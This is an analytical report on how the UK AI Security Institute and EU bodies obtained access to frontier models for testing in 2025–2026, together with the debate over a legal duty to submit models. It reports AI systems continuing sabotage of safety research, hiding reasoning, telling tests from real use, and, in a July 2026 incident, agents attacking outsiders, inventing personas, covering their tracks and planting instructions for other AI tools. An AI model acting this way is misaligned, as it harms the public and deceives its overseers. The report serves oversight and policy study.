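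The companies' own statements also support political alignment as an explanation for access. OpenAI explains its agreements by saying developers must work closely with "allied governments that bring deep expertise in machine learning, national security, and metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement). The 2025 cases can't show whether alliance or expertise mattered more, because both partners had both. Anthropic describes the same kinds of access for CAISI and AISI, although the American body was much smaller. Separating the two explanations would require an expert tester from a country that isn't allied with the United States, or an allied tester with a poor reputation, and neither appears in these accounts.

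### What the access did not include

The companies described some of the deepest cooperation any government had then had with a frontier developer, but most of it was a strong form of black-box access with a lot of documents. Neither company mentions giving AISI the model's weights, access to its internal states or permission to fine-tune it. From the classifier scores and the monitors' chain of thought, testers could see something of how the safeguards reached a decision, but nothing of how the main model did.

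Lack of access to the weights matters less for testing jailbreaks than it seems, since a criminal who uses a commercial model doesn't have them either. It matters more for risks that come from the model itself, such as deliberate underperformance in a test. Irving writes that research that needs full white-box access to the most capable models goes most smoothly inside a company. He once thought that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged there, but he now calls that view "a bad take" because independent researchers can pursue approaches that companies neglect.

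His post also explains why safeguards against misuse were the natural place to start. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model for biological harm, and they have built defences, so AISI can concentrate on breaking them. There is much less agreement about whether and how people could lose control of an AI system. When AISI began research on AI control, which covers ways of keeping a model in check even if it acts against its operators, no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers had to build simulated ones to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind. Companies can give outside testers access only to safeguards they have already built, so there is less to test where there is less agreement about the risks.

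AISI's deep access to safeguards did not guarantee it much time to test each new model. Its test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was short, though Anthropic praised their sustained collaboration that same year. Months of work on a classifier can carry over from one model to the next, but a new model's abilities have to be tested afresh.

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in an April 2026 interview that no outside body knows the rules the systems are built to follow. She has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser since August 2025 (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). AISI had seen some rules by the time of the interview, since Anthropic had supplied its lists of prohibited requests and its criteria for judging answers, and OpenAI its guidance on biological misuse. Testers could tell from these which answers the safeguards should block.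 The documents covered a small part of what a company trains a model to do, and Leung was presumably talking about the rest. A tester who doesn't know the other rules can record that a model behaved strangely but may be unable to tell whether the company intended it.

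## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: tested in Britain, not in the EU

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. AISI published test results for it within a week of the announcement. As far as the public record shows, no EU authority had access to the model that month.

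### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have since repaired both.

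An attacker with the model could have found the same flaws, so Anthropic gave it to defenders first. The 11 launch partners were all American and included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, but Anthropic did not name them. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and limited their use of the model by contract to cyber security work. It monitored that use for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, which it would have done in a public product.

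The US government was the only one Anthropic mentioned talking to about the model. The company also argued that the model's new abilities were a reason for "the US and its allies" to keep a decisive lead in AI.

Some people doubted Anthropic's claims. Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell also promotes it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. In April, before that comparison was possible, other governments needed someone without a stake in the product to check Anthropic's claims.

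### AISI's evaluation

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The simpler ones were capture-the-flag tasks of increasing difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, while a real attack combines many steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts,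 and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

With only ten attempts, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps completed is a better way to compare the two models because it uses every attempt, although it counts an easy step the same as a hard one.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would do against industrial machinery. A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling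 Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

AISI acknowledged that its April test networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it had been given access, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests probably understated the model's ability in one respect, since results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

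Some later accounts omitted these qualifications. CEPA described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI had not tested the model against any secure infrastructure, and the model had failed the one simulation that resembled an industrial site.

### How early AISI had the model

AISI published its report on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. That is very little time to run ten long attempts on each network, check the results and write them up, so the testers had almost certainly started before the announcement.

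Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the announcement, supports this. It says that Anthropic gave the model to outside groups "including government organizations", which it does not name. One of these testers found that an early version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, but that it failed a simulation of operational technology. The tester was most likely AISI. The two accounts differ on how long an expert would need for the network attack. Anthropic puts it at over 10 hours and AISI at 20, but both figures are rough estimates.

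Another set of tests in the same document also looks like AISI's work. The testers had Mythos Preview work as an AI research assistant, and checked whether it would sabotage safety research and whether it could tell a test from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes AISI asking both questions about a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The testers saw no sabotage when they left Mythos Preview to itself. When they placed it in the middle of a task in which sabotage had already begun, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning did not match its output. The testers warned that the model could often recognise a test and might behave differently in real work.

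If AISI ran both sets of tests, it had several versions of the model before release and could read the full chain of thought. That is strong black-box access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Anthropic notes, though, that the outside tests of AI research ability were "severely time constrained". The company had first made the model available to its own staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

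There is little sign that AISI's findings changed the release. Anthropic says it used the results of outside testing in its overall risk assessment, but that it restricted the model because of its own discoveries of software flaws. AISI's influence is easier to see outside the company. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had already acted on AISI's findings, though the reports do not give details. At the end of April, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quoted the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that "many other countries" wanted to learn from AISI. She named France, Germany and Canada as countries Britain would work with.

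### What the other authorities had

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was the best informed of the European authorities willing to discuss Mythos Preview. Its president, Claudia Plattner, told ZDFheute (*Claude Mythos von Anthropic*) that her agency had learned something about how the model worked by talking to its developers at Anthropic, but had not been able to test it. She expected upheaval in how organisations handle software flaws, and thought that in the medium term there might be no undiscovered flaws of the classic kind left.

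POLITICO asked eight national cyber security agencies in Europe about the model, and only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. ENISA declined to comment, according to The Decoder's summary of the survey, *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the EU's Code of Practice, but did not answer when asked whether the talks covered Mythos or whether the office had access to the model.

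In May Plattner told German members of parliament at a closed meeting that neither EU nor national authorities had tested the model and that her agency had to rely on its British and American counterparts. Antena 3's Romanian report *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"* relays this account from POLITICO. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) named ENISA as the first EU agency due to receive the model.

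Access was uneven within the United States too. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, was using the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants and banks, did not have it.

| Body | Main job | Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, UK | Testing models | Tested it and published results |
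| CAISI, US | Testing models | Reportedly testing it |
| NSA, US | Signals intelligence | Using it |
| CISA, US | Civilian cyber defence | A briefing, no access |
| BSI, Germany | National cyber defence | Talks with the developers, no testing |
| ENISA, EU | Support for member states' cyber defence | No comment at the time; no access |
| AI Office, EU | Supervising general-purpose models | Regular dialogue with Anthropic; no answer about Mythos |

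AISI's proper counterpart in the EU is the safety unit of the AI Office, whose position in April is the least documented of any body in the table. AISI is usually compared instead with the BSI and ENISA, which are cyber defence agencies. The table weakens that comparison because their American equivalent was also excluded, even though Anthropic is an American company.

### How good a natural experiment it was

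In April 2026, Anthropic let a British body test Claude Mythos Preview, while EU bodies went without. This looks like a natural experiment, in which events set up a comparison between two cases that differ in the factor of interest and are otherwise alike. The company, the model and the month were the same. If market size decided access, the EU, with about 450 million people, should have come first.

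Anthropic was not offering Mythos Preview on any market, so it had no sales to European consumers to lose. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that this was why the EU had been sidelined, since a model on the EU market would have brought binding obligations. But the Commission's guidelines treat even a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS thought it unclear whether the Act applied to Mythos at all. It wrote that Anthropic could probably have relied on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the Commission could not fine companies like Anthropic until 2 August 2026 in any case.

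The episode shows that having a large market does not bring early access to a model the developer is holding back. It is weak evidence about access to models a developer wants to sell in Europe. The EU's importance as a market still had some effect. Anthropic sold other models there and had signed the Code of Practice, which is presumably why the AI Office had a regular dialogue with it, but that dialogue did not include testing Mythos Preview.

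A second difficulty is that the public hears about access far more often than about refusals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no rule requires anyone to tell the British Parliament or the public when a developer turns AISI down. There is also no public record of whether the AI Office or ENISA asked for Mythos Preview before 7 April, and they might not have known then that it existed. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, told POLITICO that Europe had no plan for securing access to such models. If nobody in Brussels asked, the contrast between Britain and the EU would show a difference in preparation, and Anthropic would not have had to choose between them.

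### Other things that set Britain apart

The Decoder attributes the difference to technical skill, saying that Anthropic was willing to cooperate with Europe but found nobody there able to work at the same level. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but as recently as autumn 2025 it had unfilled leadership posts and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs. AISI had simulated networks ready when the model arrived. Anthropic also let METR and Epoch AI, two private research groups, test Mythos Preview before release. Neither controls access to a market or has legal authority, so Anthropic does give outsiders access for the quality of their work. Both are based in the United States, however, so their access is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats foreign organisations.

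Anthropic's habit of working with AISI may explain AISI's access to Mythos Preview as much as AISI's skill does. AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024. When it did not get to test a later version of Mythos in September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. By April 2026 Anthropic therefore had contracts, secure accounts and working contacts in place with AISI. A new tester, however good, would have needed all of these within a few weeks, for the most sensitive model the company had built. Skill still played a part, because AISI's earlier work helped to create the habit. But Anthropic may hardly have made a new decision in April, and the reasons for AISI's access go back to 2023 and 2024.

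The case for security ties with Washington rests on Britain's place in the Five Eyes and on Anthropic's references to allies. Germany is also an American ally, through NATO, so alliance alone can't explain why the BSI got conversations while AISI got the model. Britain's closer intelligence relationship with the United States might. But there is no public evidence that the American government chose which foreigners could test Mythos Preview in April. Its relations with Anthropic were poor then. The Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk", although the NSA, which belongs to that department, used its model anyway. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model in May, when Anthropic had still not done so for Mythos. That suggests that each developer was largely deciding for itself in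 the spring. By September Washington was intervening directly, so the case for security ties is stronger for that period than for April.

Google DeepMind's presence in London helps AISI recruit, and AISI has a research agreement with the company. DeepMind is therefore one reason Britain has the skill to test frontier models, and it matters more for whether an EU body could assemble a similar team. It is often listed as a separate reason for Britain's access, but a competitor's London offices give Anthropic no obvious reason to share a model with the British government.

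AISI cannot fine anybody, whereas the Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, including for refusing to make a model available for evaluation. A cautious company might hesitate to show an especially dangerous model to a body that could soon fine it. But this explains only the AI Office's position, since neither ENISA nor the BSI was due to gain that power over Anthropic. OpenAI faced the same fines and still made its offer. The prospect of fines may even encourage a company to cooperate early, in the hope of gentler treatment later.

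A simpler explanation for the exclusion of the BSI and ENISA may be that defence agencies want to use the model, while AISI wanted to measure it. Measuring it takes a few accounts and a few weeks. A defence agency wants to run it for months on the networks it protects and to pass on what it finds. Some German officials were also interested in using it for attack. inSüdthüringen's *Claude Mythos* reports a fear in several agencies that software flaws, which investigators use to read encrypted messages, might in future be available only to selected American agencies. Anthropic had reason to be more careful with requests of that kind, even from a friendly state. This explanation fits CISA's exclusion but not the NSA's access, unless the American government has a claim on an American company that Germany lacks.

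### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be the correspondence between Anthropic and EU bodies. If those bodies asked for the model before or just after 7 April, Anthropic's replies would show whether it objected to their security, their lack of a technical team or their legal role, or had no time. If they never asked, most of the explanations above do not apply, because Anthropic had no request to refuse.

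Other countries' institutes would be the next best source of evidence. If Anthropic turned down a capable team from Canada, intelligence ties alone could not explain Britain's access. Testing by France's institute, INESIA, would be especially informative because it is inside the EU but does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If INESIA had received the model and the AI Office had not, the AI Office's power to fine would look like an important reason. The Star reports only that neither country's institute received Mythos for safety testing.

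Changes over time are also useful evidence, because a team can stay the same while its access changes. ENISA went from no access in April to an offer by 1 June. It can't have built a team like AISI's in eight weeks, so Anthropic didn't change its mind because of a sudden rise in ENISA's technical standing. But the offer was a place in Project Glasswing, which gives access to defenders, not evaluators.

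That difference suggests that the depth of a body's access is a better test of credibility's role than whether it has access at all. A company under political pressure can easily provide the finished model with a login and a usage limit. It is much harder to make a reluctant company share the unreleased versions and full chain of thought that Anthropic's outside testers had in early 2026. If EU bodies get access through pressure but receive only the finished product, while testers with a good reputation get the rest, then credibility explains the depth of access even where it does not decide who gets access.

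## The British test incident of July 2026 and the case for a legal duty

AISI's standing with the companies depends partly on its record of handling dangerous models safely. That record suffered in late July 2026, when AI agents being tested at the institute attacked real people and organisations over the internet.

### What went wrong in the test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident that began as a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which the institute measures hacking ability. Staff ran seven models on an old range and a new one, 122 runs in all. They switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the most the models could do, and gave the agents open internet access so the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not clearly needed that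 instruction.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a single Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful code, and planted instructions where it expected other AI tools to read them. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

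An agent overstepped in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI also could not establish how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

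On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, three days before the alert. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems because nobody had built a monitor to watch this test as it ran.

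### How far AISI was to blame

AISI named several causes. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so that there appeared to be no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain the incident, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

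AISI had some warning. On 21 July it reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. On the same day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The Hugging Face case was the clearer warning, because models under test had attacked a real company rather than cheated inside a simulation. AISI's agents began to misbehave four days later, and nobody had reconsidered their internet access in the meantime.

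In AISI's defence, evaluators commonly gave models open internet access and disabled classifiers, and the companies also had accidents that summer. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cyber evaluations built by one outside partner. Meta disclosed on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test by the security firm Irregular. But in the Anthropic and Meta cases somebody had connected the model by mistake, whereas AISI had allowed internet access deliberately.

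AISI also presented the incident as a finding, writing that the institute existed to uncover this kind of behaviour in "a controlled evaluation". This is partly fair, since the institute had never seen a model deceive people so clearly without prompting, and the companies needed to know that this could happen. But "controlled" is too strong a word, because nobody was monitoring the test live and it reached members of the public.

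AISI handled the disclosure better than the test. It published its account by 6 August, at most nine days after the discovery, although the committee that later examined the incident found that Britain had no mandatory incident reporting. Before publishing, it told GitHub, where most of the activity had taken place, and helped to remove what the agents had left there. It also named both models, which it had not done in its Trends Report the year before.

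AISI promised finer controls on internet access, live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. It first followed up on 1 October, when it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack and the lessons for oversight. AISI had also said that METR would carry out an independent review, but AISI's list of posts up to 26 October does not include one.

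### Whether companies or ministers trusted AISI less

There is no public evidence that any company reduced AISI's access because of the incident. OpenAI had the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in early September, about five weeks after the agents' attacks. On 28 September AISI published a test based on the same kind of behaviour. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Despite this unfavourable result, AISI was still running OpenAI's models with the safeguards off late in the year, in the Zero Energy test.

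The record with Anthropic is less clear. The company planned to study the transcripts of AISI's runs alongside those of its own incidents, which suggests they were still cooperating. But in September it did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal. The White House's request explains the second. The timing of the first is consistent with Anthropic losing confidence in AISI, since Anthropic's model had taken 17 of the 19 actions. But no public evidence connects the refusal to the incident, and Anthropic would have little reason to announce a loss of confidence.

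Ministers continued to praise the institute. In October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called it "a brilliant part of the British state". Twelve days later the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times). That is nearly two years of its existing funding. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, based his warning to MPs on AISI's assessment that AI might outrun human control, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

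The nature of the accident probably helped AISI's reputation survive it. A company deciding whether to share a model worries most about theft and leaks, and AISI's report mentions no loss of company secrets. The agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and the people at risk were outsiders who had never agreed to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic were also in a weak position to complain because they had just had similar accidents. A leak of the weaknesses that Anthropic had disclosed to AISI would be a much harder test of its reputation.

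### Parliament's complaints

AISI took longer to arrange a meeting with MPs than to publish its account of the incident. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to Henry de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted the meeting for its inquiry into AI and work. AISI eventually proposed a date during the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy of the letter to the minister.

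The incident must have taken up much of the institute's August, which may explain part of the delay. But MPs are among the few outsiders who can question AISI with any authority. The institute publishes only some of its findings, its staff have signed non-disclosure agreements, and a company that dislikes its conclusions has no formal decision to appeal. Delays in dealing with Parliament therefore matter more at AISI than at a regulator that has to give public reasons for what it does.

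Another letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, raised the question of independence. Anthropic had given Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, a global lobbying role, and he meant to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. She did not ask about AISI's own incident, which had been public for a month.

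Clifford's move shows how small the circle of people in this field is, but it is not evidence that AISI's testing is biased, because he does not work there. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that AISI set up a major research programme with ARIA. AISI would then be the partner of a body whose chair, if he stays, is paid by a company AISI tests. There is a similar problem inside AISI, where a tester who hopes to work at Anthropic one day has a reason to go easy on it. Non-disclosure agreements protect the companies but do not remove that incentive.

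People who can test frontier models mostly learned how at the companies that build them. If AISI refused to hire them, it would find fewer faults and the companies would take it less seriously. The pay that many of its staff turned down is also some evidence of their motives. Publishing results and inviting a second tester to check them would be a better safeguard than a ban on hiring from those companies, which is another reason the METR review matters.

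### What voluntary access cannot do

Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out the main objections in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It called AISI's work "invaluable" but listed the lack of a legal power to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear of an incident, or that any action will follow when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

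The government has responded to the first point by saying that access works in practice. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This was a fair defence in July, but it covered only three developers, and by September two of them were holding models back.

AISI cannot stop a release, and it is hard to find a British body that can. At a hearing in February, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked the minister, Narayan, which regulators could block a risky AI system. He could point only to the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said that otherwise regulators mostly check compliance after release. She observed that medicines, unlike AI systems, need approval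 in advance. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than like a medicine, and that AISI made up for the lack of prior approval by assessing models before release and helping developers reduce the risks.

The weakness of this reply is that AISI can help only if the developer accepts its help, and outsiders do not know how much of its advice companies have declined. However, companies are more willing to cooperate because AISI has no veto.

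Critics also worry that a tester that depends on the firms it judges will soften its verdicts to get access again. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra counts against this, because OpenAI kept cooperating after an embarrassing result. But this is one case, and OpenAI was under heavy political pressure that autumn to appear transparent.

### The debate on a legal duty

Calls for legislation date back as far as the complaints about access. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. In its reply to the Commons committee that had criticised the lack of access, the new Labour government said it would soon consult on its promised binding rules and would also give AISI a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen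 AISI's voluntary work with developers. The bill never appeared, and while a statutory basis might have made the institute harder to abolish, it would not have obliged anyone to hand over a model.

The accidents of summer 2026 revived the question of a legal duty. In early August Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law.

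At the Labour conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil suit but is not forbidden to train. Either way, the argument has no bearing on AISI's access, because the models AISI tests come mostly from companies that train them outside Britain.

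On 12 October Narayan moved a little towards legislation, promising in his speech to "legislate wherever necessary". He put expertise first and compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports building a skilled institute, but it supports a law equally, since the inspectors had statutes to enforce and AISI has none.

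Byrne's committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the plan. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could order independent checks of a company's safety claims, delay or ban a release, and pause risky training and testing. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI. Australia had announced a similar division of labour eight days earlier. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that frontier companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, under a new regulator that would draw on the Australian institute's expertise. Australia has not yet published draft legislation.

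Burnham has not gone that far. The Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he conceded the existing approach might not always be sufficient. He wants international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risk, and hopes to secure it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) found that the government was still refusing to commit to new laws as of 1 December.

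### What compulsion might cost

The case against a duty to submit models starts with the information companies volunteered in 2025, such as Anthropic's list of known weaknesses. A law can require a company to supply a model, but it would be hard to make engineers say where they suspect their own defences are weak. If a finding could lead to a ban or a fine, company lawyers would probably vet what the engineers told the testers. AISI might then learn less about each model, even if it had access to more of them.

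This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Labour's promise of a law did not deter Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI offered the Commission access in May 2026 even though the Commission would soon have the power to fine it. Neither power had taken effect, however, and companies may become more guarded once a regulator can use what they disclose. Still, a legal minimum doesn't stop a company from giving more, and a company that wants expert criticism of its safeguards would still want it under a legal duty.

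The campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator. This would combine expertise and authority from the start, but engineers would then be confiding in the body that could punish their employer. A separate regulator would avoid this problem only if there were limits on what AISI could pass to it. Australia has not settled a related question, since its announcement, as Piper Alderman notes, does not limit how officials may use what companies disclose in incident reports.

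Parliament would also have to decide what a company must submit. eWeek asks whether a requirement would cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had open internet access and was running without its cyber classifiers, so a duty to submit the commercial product could have missed the behaviour. A duty to submit models with their protections removed would give AISI more dangerous systems, and after July it would be hard to justify without binding containment rules for AISI as well.

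The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but the duty would be only as strong as Britain's market leverage. It would do little to secure testing of a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off the market. If Washington asked a company to hold a model back, a British duty would force that company to refuse one of the two governments.

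## Washington's control over foreign testing, June to October 2026

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models, and in September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. These months are the hardest case for the argument that credibility secures access, because a tester can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its work.

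### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter suspended all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

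Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It also objected publicly. The letter contained no explanation of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that they were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws.

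Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look minor, but outsiders can repeat the tests on the other models, which were already on sale.

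Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers found the letter novel. The Commerce Department had held for years that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department the authority over remote access that Lutnick assumed it already had. He also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which the department had never used to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive overturned.

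AISI gave up asking for model weights in 2023 and tests closed models through a connection to the developer's servers. If sending a model's answers abroad counts as an export, the Commerce Department can require a licence for each of those tests. Remote access made companies comfortable with British testing, but it also made that testing dependent on a connection that Washington could order the companies to close.

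Ten days before Lutnick's directive imposed a licence on one company, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invited companies to show the government new models before release. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the voluntary testing period at 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying.

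The directive ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House noted that the organisations that got the model back were all American. Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

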